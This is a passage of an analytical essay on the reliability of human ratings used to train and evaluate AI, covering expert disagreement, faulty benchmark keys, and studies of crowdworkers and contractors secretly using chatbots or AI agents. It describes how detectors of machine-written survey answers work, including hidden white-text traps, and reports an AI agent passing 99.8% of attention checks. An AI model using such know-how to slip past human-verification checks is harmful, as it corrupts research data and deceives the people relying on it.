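Experts and lay readers can have opposite preferences in creative writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 people with training from leading US writing programmes. These writers imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words, as did ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

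When the models worked from a prompt, the trained writers chose the AI passage as better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57%. (The paper reports these results as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82 and describes the first as a nearly eightfold preference for human writing. Its own predicted probabilities imply that the ratio of choices is the square root of the odds ratio, so the preference was a little under three to one.)

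The general readers' lean towards AI was too consistent to be chance, but individual readers agreed little with one another (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers).

The researchers then trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Both groups now preferred the AI passages, the trained writers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. The writers had therefore objected to habits of the prompted models, including clichés, that the extra training largely removed, and weren't simply favouring human prose. A developer who relied on the general readers' choices would have had little reason to remove those habits. The trained writers had also written the human passages, which weakens the comparison. None judged their own, but they may have favoured the style of people with the same training.

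Raters without training can also misread emotional conversations. In examples from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers disagreed over whether a reply dismissed someone's feelings or validated them, but no two experts disagreed in this way on the same conversations. One crowdworker justified a score with the phrase "I reconnected with an old friend", which isn't directly about feelings.

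The gap is harder to measure in medicine and law when a study recruits only professionals. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers judged responses of deliberately varied quality to 30 legal tasks, sometimes with a checklist and sometimes by comparing pairs. A study like this can show which method suits lawyers better, but not how much worse non-lawyers would do.

### How much do experts agree?

HealthBench is an OpenAI test of medical answers in which physicians decide whether a response meets particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

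Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because the physicians judged the criteria met 77% of the time. Two people who ticked boxes at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 1 − 0.225/0.354 = 0.36. This is lower than the 0.45 or so among InstructGPT's contractors, though the tasks are too different to conclude that physicians are worse raters. It is also far below the usual minimum of 0.667.

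Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in decisions, so finding stricter or more lenient ones would make little difference. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases whose prompts lacked context or were ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where only the medical knowledge was uncertain. Clearer test cases would therefore remove some of the disagreement, although these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation.

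Some of the rest may come from physicians who would not give the same answer twice. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with a borderline diagnosis gave the same diagnosis as before only 53% of the time.

Agreement can also depend on which model the experts are grading. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions about the same responses from 11 models. Their agreement score fell below 0.6 in about 6% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The measure may exaggerate this difference, because it gives equal weight to agreement on criteria that a response met and on those it failed. If one group ticks all 30 criteria and the other ticks 29, they agree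 on 97% of decisions but score only 0.49. Physicians could therefore appear to disagree about a model that meets nearly every criterion, even when they agree on almost all decisions.

GDPval's experienced professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time, no more often than InstructGPT's contractors did. This is partly because the professionals were judging more than correctness. Patwardhan and colleagues report that graders often also considered style, format and appearance, and that GPT-5's work lost mainly because of formatting errors.

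Professional translators disagree with each other too. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of translators of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, the harshest Chinese-to-English translator recorded 1.8 times as many error points per passage as the mildest.

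One expert's opinion is therefore a poor gold standard, but experts can improve their ratings by discussing them. Karpinska and colleagues brought two of the teachers in their study together to reconsider 60 stories on which they had disagreed strongly. In about 20% of cases, a teacher rejected their own earlier rating as a lapse. After discussion, the two agreed on 80% of the stories, and their remaining disagreements came from how strictly each rated.

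### Wrong answers in the key

Tests written by experts may contain many errors, even though experts should be more reliable when a question has a definite answer and they have time to work it out. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult academic questions written by specialists. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse announced that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which offers a checked and revised version of the exam, cites this estimate.

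*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 202 physics questions from the same exam. The initial grading rejected 98 of the model's answers. The audit traced 86 of these to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. The model would have scored 51% before the audit. With the 86 faulty questions removed and the grader's mistakes corrected, it scored 93% (108 out of 116). The audit also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, an expert-written test of condensed matter theory.

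An audit that starts from answers marked wrong can only raise a model's score, because it misses questions where the model and the answer key make the same mistake. Auditors may also be persuaded by a model's faulty reasoning. These are reasons to treat 93% as an upper estimate, but they would not make a test with dozens of faulty questions reliable.

### Credentials, knowledge and practice

A qualification is only a rough guide to whether someone has the knowledge a particular task requires. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Native speakers on Prolific who claimed expertise in English language got 68.5% right, and those who didn't got 69.0%, so filtering by claimed expertise would not have improved accuracy. Local students with relevant expertise, who spoke English as a second language, got 80.8%. The paper suggests that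 Prolific's description of the expertise did not make clear that it meant linguistics. Inattention may also have lowered the crowdworkers' scores.

The same caution applies to vendors' recent preference for contractors with advanced degrees. A doctorate in chemistry helps someone judge a chemistry answer, but it isn't evidence that they can judge a legal memo or a short story. It is less clear how closely buyers need to match people to tasks. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had graded, so they could have missed a real benefit.

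Practice at rating is different from expertise, but people often acquire the two together. *MENLO* (2025), which studied how natural models sound in 47 languages, used three vendor annotators per language, all certified as fluent. In 43 of the languages, the researchers also hired an expert and trained that person closely over several rounds. They then used the experts' labels as the gold standard for checking the vendor's. But the experts had also given feedback on the guidelines, so they knew better than the vendor annotators what the researchers wanted. A vendor annotator who disagreed with an expert may have had a weaker feel for the language or just less time with the instructions.

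Practice is the easiest of these things for a buyer to provide. Crowdworkers could, for example, rate 20 stories before the ones that count. Clark and colleagues got disappointing results from training, but they used at most three extra pairs of texts, so more practice might still help.

### Checking answers beyond the expert's own ability

The physics results suggest that models now outperform many specialists on the kind of question that specialists write. People can still find errors in answers to these questions, especially when they have an argument to follow and a reason to look closely. In the physics audit, the reason was that the model's answer differed from the answer key.

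*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes how contributors to a benchmark of mathematical questions caught their own mistakes. Each had to write out a solution, which the researchers did not show to the models, and in several cases doing so revealed an error in the contributor's answer. Many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing the models' replies. They could later inspect one another's questions and solutions, and their discussions led to more corrections. A language model also reviewed every question for gaps and inconsistencies. Finally, contributors rechecked their questions that no model had solved, a sensible check because a wrong answer key can make every model appear to fail.

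These procedures work because following a derivation is usually easier than inventing one. A rater who sees only two final answers, and can't work out either, has no derivation to follow and may judge by tone or length instead. Letting experts see a model's reply first also carries a risk. Some of the Leipzig contributors may have given way to a plausible argument, and the account doesn't include how many revised answers were improvements.

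Professionals can also check whether a piece of work meets its purpose. When GDPval's graders preferred the human's version, the most common reason was that the model had failed to follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok, for example, often left out promised files or didn't use the data they were given. An accountant can notice that a spreadsheet leaves out half the transactions, even if the model builds spreadsheets faster than the accountant does.

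### When to use a crowd

A buyer can test whether a crowd is good enough for the intended use by having several experts label a small sample, then adding crowdworkers one at a time. If the majority's accuracy climbs to the experts' level, as it did for "president", the errors are mostly slips and a few cheap raters will do. If it levels off too low, the raters share a misunderstanding, and the buyer needs clearer instructions or raters who know more. In Snow and colleagues' sentence task, ten workers together reached 89.7% accuracy, while experts agreed with each other 91% to 96% of the time.

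How far crowd judgements fall short can depend on which quality of a text the raters are judging. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites work that found crowdworkers unsuitable for judging usefulness and repetition but acceptable for other qualities, if researchers interpret the results with care. Experts are most worth paying for when an error is serious and hard to see, as in a translated contract or advice about a drug. They don't always cost much more. For every 200 stories, Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 on Mechanical Turk and $187.50 for the teachers.

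For some qualities, experts don't agree on an answer to compare crowd judgements with. The teachers agreed no better than chance about how enjoyable a story was, and crowdworkers agreed barely more. For a publisher who wants to know what the public will enjoy, 516 general readers are better evidence than 28 trained writers.

A rater's choice is a real preference if they would stand by it knowing what an expert knows. Someone who enjoys a passage full of clichés may still enjoy it after a trained writer points them out. But someone who picked the more confident of two answers about a drug would want to switch on learning that answer gave the wrong dose. A developer who treats that second choice as a preference trains the model to give people something they didn't want.

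## How many annotators use chatbots to do the work?

Comparisons between crowds and experts depend on the raters having made the judgements themselves. In the summer of 2023, about a third of crowdworkers asked to summarise medical research apparently used a chatbot to do it. In a later survey, a third of participants admitted having used one for written answers at some point. Researchers have found much less evidence of AI agents completing whole tasks, except on Mechanical Turk, and they disagree about how worrying it is. Contractors who train commercial models say chatbot use is common in their trade, but no published study appears to have measured it for the central task of RLHF, choosing between two responses.

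### Help with an answer, or no human at all

Published rates often combine two behaviours. In LLM-assisted responding, a person uses a language model for part of the task, such as translating the instructions, correcting the grammar or writing a whole paragraph. In agentic completion, a person gives an AI agent a link to the task, and the agent reads the pages, clicks the buttons and types the answers.

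In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) describe these as parts of a continuum with no clear cutoff. Someone who pastes every question into a chatbot and copies back the replies contributes hardly more judgement than someone who runs an agent. But the distinction matters for counting, because a person can paste only a limited number of questions in an hour, while one owner can run agents on many studies at once. A small number of agent users could therefore produce a lot of data.

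The same article shows how loosely people use these terms. Rilla and colleagues write that their lab had seen evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions. In a more detailed account, they report that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific had copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some answers were clearly machine-written, but people also copy questions into translation programs or paste in answers they drafted elsewhere.

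For the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added checks for bots. They found that 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. Sixteen people (1.6%) included an irrelevant word that the researchers had hidden in white text for machines to read. An automated bot check gave suspicious scores to 2.7%, including only two of those sixteen. The methods therefore caught mostly different people, and none of the percentages shows how many participants used chatbots.

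### Forty-six medical summaries

The best-known early estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). The study reused a task from a 2019 experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers condensed abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers summarized abstracts of about 2,000 characters in roughly 100 words, for $1 each. Removing duplicates left 46 summaries.

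The researchers first tried GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, on ten summaries they had made with ChatGPT, and it recognised only six. They therefore trained their own classifier specifically for this task. For human examples, they used the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from the 2019 experiment, which people had written before ChatGPT existed. For machine examples, they gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and collected 320 summaries. The classifier was right about 99% of the time on examples held back from training, and 97% of the time on summaries of abstracts it had not been trained on.

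The classifier gives each new summary a probability of being machine-made. Of the 46 summaries, 21 (46%) scored above 50%, and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% comes from applying these two cutoffs to the same summaries, and it leaves out the uncertainty due to the small sample. With that included, the higher estimate could be from 31% to 61%, and the lower one from 20% to 45%.

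Veselovsky and colleagues also recorded what the workers typed and pasted, which provides a separate check because the classifier did not use this information. Workers typed five of the summaries entirely by hand, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is only weak evidence that the classifier rarely mislabels human writing, because one that wrongly flagged 20% of human summaries would still label all five correctly about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

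The pasted summaries are more informative. Many workers had pasted in chunks of the original abstract, which doesn't require a chatbot. In 13 cases, the pasted summary shared very little text with the abstract, so it must have come from somewhere else. The classifier flagged 10 of these. A worker might have written a summary in a word processor and pasted it in, but the classifier would then have been unlikely to flag it.

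The researchers chose this task partly because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. The instructions also worked unchanged as a prompt, and workers often copied them, according to the logs. Workers were paid per summary, which added to the temptation to use a chatbot. At the researchers' estimate of four minutes per summary, a worker would earn $15 an hour. Someone who needed only one minute with ChatGPT would earn $60. The instructions didn't forbid using a chatbot. Chatbot use is probably less common in tasks that are quicker to do by hand or harder to put into a prompt.

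### The repeat on Prolific

A month later, the same three researchers and three colleagues repeated the task on Prolific. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports results for 168 workers, who again received no instructions about chatbots. Three ways of turning the classifier's probabilities into an overall rate of chatbot use gave 33.3%, 35.2% and 35.4%. The true rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 43%.

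The classifier flagged 55% of summaries from workers who had copied text and 9% from those who had not. Some workers in the second group may have read a chatbot's answer and typed it out. But if all the flags in that group were false alarms, and the classifier wrongly flagged other workers' own writing at the same rate, the true rate of chatbot use across all summaries would be about 27%.

Both studies are from ChatGPT's first year, and the second paper calls its estimates a baseline from before widespread adoption. In a follow-up experiment with 720 workers, those who often used ChatGPT in daily life were almost 19 percentage points more likely to use it for the task. More people have become regular users since then, so the rate for unsupervised writing tasks has probably risen. Age mattered less. The estimated probability fell by 0.18 points per year of age, or about 7 points over 40 years.

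The follow-up mainly tested ways to discourage chatbot use, but it also showed how much the estimate depends on the method. Among workers who faced no restrictions, the classifier's estimate was 27.6%, while 15.8% admitted using ChatGPT. Strict rules, which flagged impossibly fast work or leftovers from ChatGPT's web page in the pasted text, caught 10.9%. Across the whole experiment, these rules caught 31 workers, but only 11 of them admitted it. Workers caught this way may be less honest than other chatbot users, but surveys that rely on self-reports probably still miss a substantial share of users.

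### A third of what?

Estimates of chatbot use often come out at about one third. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, still puts reported use in text-rich crowd work close to that level. The several studies that seem to confirm the figure measure different things.

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked people on Prolific whether they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34 per cent said they had. The researchers had promised that admitting it would not affect anyone's eligibility for future studies, which should have encouraged honesty.

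*AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) gives a more detailed breakdown. Of about 800 participants, two-thirds had never used a model to answer survey questions, about a quarter did so sometimes, and fewer than 10% did so very often. Rilla and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that participants "routinely" use language models, but that is true of only a small minority.

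The share of answers written with a chatbot's help is therefore much lower than 34%. Suppose the occasional users, 25% of participants, use a chatbot for one answer in five, and the frequent users, 9%, for four in five. The share of all answers is then

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.8 ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. In the 2023 studies, by contrast, the classifier assessed particular summaries, so a third of the actual work apparently came from chatbots.

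Participants most often said they used a model because they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also used one when instructions were unclear. Men, Black participants, Republicans, graduates and people new to Prolific were more likely to report using one. A buyer who recruits a demographically balanced pool could therefore receive more machine-made answers from some groups than from others, which would partly defeat the purpose of balancing the pool.

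Rates also vary by platform. For *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research* (2024), Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, Clickworker and Prolific at two points in time. Reported use did not change between the surveys, but workers on Mechanical Turk reported using generative AI much more often than the others. Some of the difference may come from how willing workers on each platform are to admit it, but it fits keystroke records from 2023, in which 89% of summaries on Mechanical Turk involved pasting and 53% of workers on Prolific copied and pasted. The lack of change is less informative today, because both surveys took place before mid-2024, and agents that can operate a web browser were not yet widely available.

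### The same answers, from 2% to 56%

*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) looked for chatbot use in answers to four surveys from 2021 and three from 2023 and 2024. The study used four OpenAI models to classify whether each answer was machine-made. It also used models to generate answers to the survey questions, then looked for participants whose answers were nearly the same.

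| Method | Flagged in surveys from 2021 | Flagged in surveys from 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4 | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Close match with a model's answer | 0.2% | 2.1% |

People almost certainly wrote all the answers from 2021, so the middle column shows false alarms. GPT-4o flagged more than half the answers in one of those surveys. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the fewest mistakes of the four models. The researchers emphasise its later figure of 30.6%, which they note agrees with the estimate of around 30% by Veselovsky and colleagues.

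That agreement may well be a coincidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo's false alarm rate ranged from 1% to 14% depending on the survey, and its rate on the later surveys is unknown because they asked different questions. Its results for the three later surveys also ranged from 18% to 49%. The matching method, by contrast, misses anyone whose chatbot phrased the answer differently. The increase in every row is fairly good evidence that chatbot use rose after 2021, but the table gives little indication of how much.

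Keystroke records avoid some of these problems. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes three Prolific studies with 928 participants between May and July 2025. The researchers flagged anyone who had pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then compared the keystrokes with the answer by hand. About 9% of participants had submitted something they could not have typed, even though the researchers had tried to deter cheating.

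This 9% includes people who got their answers from a website or another person, and it misses those who retyped a chatbot's reply. It doesn't show that chatbot use has fallen since 2023, because the tasks were different and measures to deter chatbot use in the 2023 Prolific experiment had cut it by up to about half. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of researchers with crowdsourcing experience had noticed chatbot use in their data, which is not the share of annotators who use chatbots.

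### From workers to labels

Even an accurate count of the workers who use chatbots may understate how much of a dataset they produce. Nearly everyone in the 2023 studies wrote a single summary, so the share of workers and the share of summaries were the same. Annotation projects usually let people do as many items as they like. If a third of the workers use a chatbot and complete three times as many items as the others, their share of the labels is

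(1/3 × 3) / (1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1) = 0.60

Roughly 20 people made about 80% of the comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 pool. In a pool that concentrated, the share of comparisons made with a chatbot would depend mostly on the habits of those 20, so a survey of everyone in the pool could greatly overestimate or underestimate it.

### Can agents take part, and do they?

AI agents can pass the attention checks that survey designers use to catch bots and careless people. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), published in *PNAS*, reports that an AI agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard checks.

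The experiment tested what an agent can do and didn't measure how many people use one. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, believes AI fraud is already happening but acknowledges that nobody has precisely measured its extent.

Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and several colleagues tried to measure this. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, they flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The study's later abstract, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, describes the 5,200 respondents as 13 groups from 10 platforms and reports rates of 11% to 16% for Mechanical Turk and at most 1% everywhere else.

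Even the Mechanical Turk responses may not have come from language models. Those answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, but when the researchers gave the survey to three AI chatbots, the chatbots did better than humans on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that the flagged responses probably came from crude scripted bots, which have been a problem in online surveys for decades.

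Another possible explanation is that the detector caught crude bots but missed capable agents, in which case the flagged responses would look just as bad. The evidence against this is a pilot test in which the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and cleared all 124 completed by humans. However, the 125 came from only five systems, 25 from each, and four of these were ordinary commercial products (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity) that weren't designed to look human in a survey. A cheat who tries to avoid detection may be harder to catch.

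The test also doesn't rule out false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of humans would still clear 124 in a row about 8% of the time, so the flags outside Mechanical Turk, at 1% or less, could all be mistakes. Gordon's team also recruited people with high approval ratings, as careful researchers do, so the results don't apply to buyers who accept anyone.

### Interests on both sides

Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, funded the study and created the detector. Two of the study's authors work for the company and a third used to advise it. The others are academics who told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them for their contributions. Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate, points to Prolific's financial stake and says outsiders can't verify the results because the company hasn't given them access to the detector. Natalia Pinzón, who studies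 the integrity of survey data at the University of California, Davis, and took no part in the study, called it "rigorous".

Prolific benefits if customers believe that its participants are human, but it also launched checks for bots in February 2026, which are more attractive to customers who are worried about them. In an open letter, its chief executive, Bradley, describes the threat as more hypothetical than empirical for now, but says that the finding doesn't make him comfortable. Most of Prolific's competitors also did well on the measure of agents, which is some evidence against bias in the company's favour.

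*Reply to Westwood*, a short paper by Rothschild, Barari, Gordon and two others (2026), directly criticises Westwood's work. They published it online after *PNAS* rejected it in May 2026. In the paper, they disclose that Gordon works for Prolific and that Rothschild used to advise the company.

Their main complaint is that Westwood's work conflates three things: a person who gets help from a language model, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that joins a survey panel and keeps taking part with no human involved. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. To stay on a platform such as Prolific, an independent agent would also need a verified identity, a credible history and behaviour that doesn't resemble that of other agents.

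They also object to a follow-up by Westwood and Samuel Frederick, which presents AI contamination as "real and substantial". They think the rate it reports is probably too high because there is no sign that the pair used routine measures to discourage people from getting help. They add that the follow-up omits the questionnaire, sampling method and analysis, and that Westwood hasn't released the agent's code.

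Each side therefore says that the other's central evidence can't be checked. Both have an understandable reason for secrecy, since cheats could use Westwood's agent and practise against Prolific's detector. An independent group with confidential access to both could test the agent against the detector, which would answer the most important objection to Gordon's result.

The disagreement is mostly about agents. Gordon and Rothschild both worked on the 2023 study estimating that a third of Prolific workers used chatbots for summaries. The abstract of Gordon's new study again reports that people use language models to help with answers, especially on difficult or open-ended questions. It also reports that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform are several times larger than the effects of either agents or assistance.

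*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives a much less reassuring estimate. It used tests that separated verified humans from three AI agents. On seven online platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed the tests, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person. The researchers interpret the failures as a sign of agents. But people probably pay more attention when supervised in person than at home, so careless humans could account for some of the gap. Carelessness is a less convincing explanation for 41% than for 6%. Differences in platforms and participant screening may partly explain why these results differ from Gordon's, but the two studies can't both be right about how common agents are on a typical platform.

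Rothschild and colleagues' argument about identity is less reassuring for buyers of annotation than for pollsters. An agent doesn't need its own history if a real worker with a verified account hands over the tasks, and Outlier accounts are sold on a black market. Workers also have more to gain from automating annotation, because a survey usually pays each participant once, while an annotation project may pay the same person for hundreds of similar items.

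### The people who train commercial models

All these studies concern crowdworkers and survey participants, not the contractors who train models through data vendors. The contractors' agreements often forbid chatbots and their employers monitor them, which should reduce use. But many depend on the work for most of their income, have tight time limits and can be fired for poor output, which makes chatbots more attractive. The evidence about these contractors comes from interviews, leaked documents and company statements, not measurements.

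In June 2026, *New Scientist* published interviews with several such workers under false names. According to HuffPost Greece's retelling of the article, "Alice" said the practice was very widespread. She said every company she had worked for had clear rules and was trying to catch people, but she did not think they could stop it. In a passage from the original reposted by Infrapink, a forum user, she says that "only the sloppiest of users" get caught. She felt no guilt, and said that companies that wanted good data should offer good contracts.

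"Bob" worked for Outlier, first as an annotator who secretly used AI and then in a more senior role that included catching others who did. A monitoring program took screenshots of workers' desktops at random moments, and he checked them for chatbots in open tabs and folders whose names revealed AI use. He said management had at times mildly tolerated AI use and at other times banned it outright.

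"Carol" first used a model to check her work against the guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. Then it became easier to run everything through one. Many of her current projects involve inventing scenarios, and she uses one model to help create the scenario and another to help make the accompanying files. A yes-or-no question about AI use can mislead, because she would have answered yes both when a model only checked her own work and later, when models helped produce most of it.

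For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. One said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that companies constantly dismiss people for it. Another admitted using it because "I just needed a little boost," and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

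Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Mercor did not say in the statement how many people it had removed.

The testimony is good evidence that the practice exists at several companies and that people have lost work over it, but it isn't enough to estimate what percentage of workers do it. One of Cox's sources said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but 100 people would sound like tons and would be only 2% of 5,000. Contractors also post work in Slack channels to ask whether it is AI, and a source said that the answer is usually yes. But they post only work that already looks suspicious, and the replies are other contractors' opinions. Workers who cheat also have a reason to believe that everyone else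 does.

The number of dismissals is no better as a measure. It would rise if a company became stricter, even with no change in chatbot use, and some of the people dismissed may be innocent. If Alice is right that only careless users get caught, the number also leaves out most careful users.

### Choosing between two responses

No published study seems to have measured how often raters use a chatbot to choose between two responses, although reward models are trained on these choices. The methods used to estimate chatbot use in summaries don't work here, because a click leaves no text for a classifier to examine and involves no typing to record.

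Developers have at least considered that annotators might use chatbots. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large collection of preference data, included sentences about the use of language models in its instructions for human annotators. It removed those sentences when it gave the same instructions to models acting as judges.

The rate could be lower or higher than for summaries, depending on the task. Comparing two short, simple answers takes perhaps half a minute, and pasting them and the question into a chatbot would take about as long. But reading two 2,000-word legal memos at 250 words a minute takes 16 minutes, while a chatbot can give a verdict almost immediately. The temptation is therefore greatest for long, specialised work, where buyers also pay the most for human expertise.

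Many projects, including Project Lily, also ask for written explanations. A rater might read both responses, choose honestly and have a chatbot write the critique. A detector could then correctly identify the critique as machine-written even though the preference was the rater's own. Another rater might ask a chatbot which response is better and write a short explanation by hand, which wouldn't reveal that the chatbot made the choice.

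Unlike someone who has to write a summary, a rater who only has to pick A or B can save effort without a chatbot by clicking without reading. A fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. Buyers try to catch careless raters by mixing in items with known answers, which makes random clicking risky and gives a rater in a hurry a reason to ask a chatbot instead.

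## What does chatbot use do to the labels?

Using a chatbot can improve every answer in a dataset but still make the dataset less useful. The summaries that crowdworkers apparently produced with ChatGPT in 2023 contained more of the important terms than hand-written ones, but were also much more alike. When annotators see a model's suggested labels, they adopt most of them, which raises the model's measured accuracy and the agreement between annotators even if the labels are no better. Copying a chatbot's answers to factual questions may well improve the data, because current models label many kinds of text more accurately than crowdworkers do. But when the question is which response a rater prefers, a chatbot's choice isn't evidence of what the rater wanted.

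### Better summaries, less variety

In Veselovsky and colleagues' experiments on Prolific, the summaries that their classifier labelled as machine-made kept 40.1% of the key terms from the original abstract, compared with 31.2% for those it labelled as human. An earlier study of the same task had found that the share of key terms kept closely tracks people's ratings of quality. Theiterations labelled as machine-made were also more similar to one another, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the others.

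Some of that similarity comes from how the researchers sorted the summaries. The classifier flags text that resembles ChatGPT's, so the summaries it flags will tend to resemble one another. The result for key terms is more reliable, because the researchers found much the same difference when they replaced the classifier with workers' own admissions or with their strict rules for detecting ChatGPT use.

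Chatbot use can make summaries both better and more uniform. Suppose an abstract makes ten important points. Each person mentions three of them, chosen at random, while a chatbot always mentions the same four. A chatbot summary then covers more points than a person's. But 20 people will almost certainly mention all ten points between them, while 20 chatbot summaries will still mention only four. The chance that all 20 people leave out a given point is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

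The chatbot's summary is the better choice for someone who needs only one to read. Human summaries are better for learning what people notice in an abstract, which was the purpose of the 2019 experiment that supplied this task. That experiment studied how information gets lost as it passes from person to person. Variety also matters if the summaries are used to train a model, because the chatbot's summaries would all leave out six of the ten points.

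### Taking the model's suggestions

Labels leave less room for style than summaries do, but annotators can still copy them from a model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested what happens when crowdworkers see a model's labels before choosing their own. They recruited 410 annotators on Prolific, who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part of the experiment, five people read each of 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose which of 20 themes it contained.

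One group worked without help. A second saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4 below the excerpt, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted on the form. The last three groups could change or ignore the suggestions.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
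| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's accuracy (F1) against the annotators' majority | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

(The last two figures in the right-hand column are for the plain list of suggestions.)

The suggestions didn't save any time, though the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better on the built-in comprehension questions.

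F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model applies a label where the humans did and seldom elsewhere. GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the human labels were made with its suggestions, although its own labels had not changed. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The suggestions would also have changed a researcher's conclusions about the speakers in the conversations. "Basing decisions on data" went from the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination to a tie for second most common.

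We can't tell from these results whether the new labels were worse. With 20 themes to keep in mind, unaided annotators probably overlooked some that applied, and GPT-4 may have helped the others notice these. The annotators were also ordinary crowdworkers on a task with few clear answers, so the majority view of unaided annotators is an unreliable standard.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 US crowdworkers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew which ones people missed. Participants caught 82% of garbled figures, such as ones with two digits swapped, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a reporting rule, even though the rules were on the screen. Every participant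 saw suggested figures, so the study can't show how well people would have done without them.

Participants with a favourable view of AI let more errors through than sceptics did, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic traits did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People who like AI are probably more likely to consult a chatbot without being asked. If so, the annotators who rely on chatbots are among the least likely to notice a chatbot's mistakes.

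### A grader that only seems to improve

GPT-4's apparent improvement is a case of circular measurement, and copying can produce the same effect without the buyer's knowledge. Suppose a developer has an automated grader that agrees with people's own judgements 65% of the time. It agrees with labels copied from a popular chatbot 90% of the time, because the two models learned from similar data. If 30% of the "human" labels are copies, the measured agreement is

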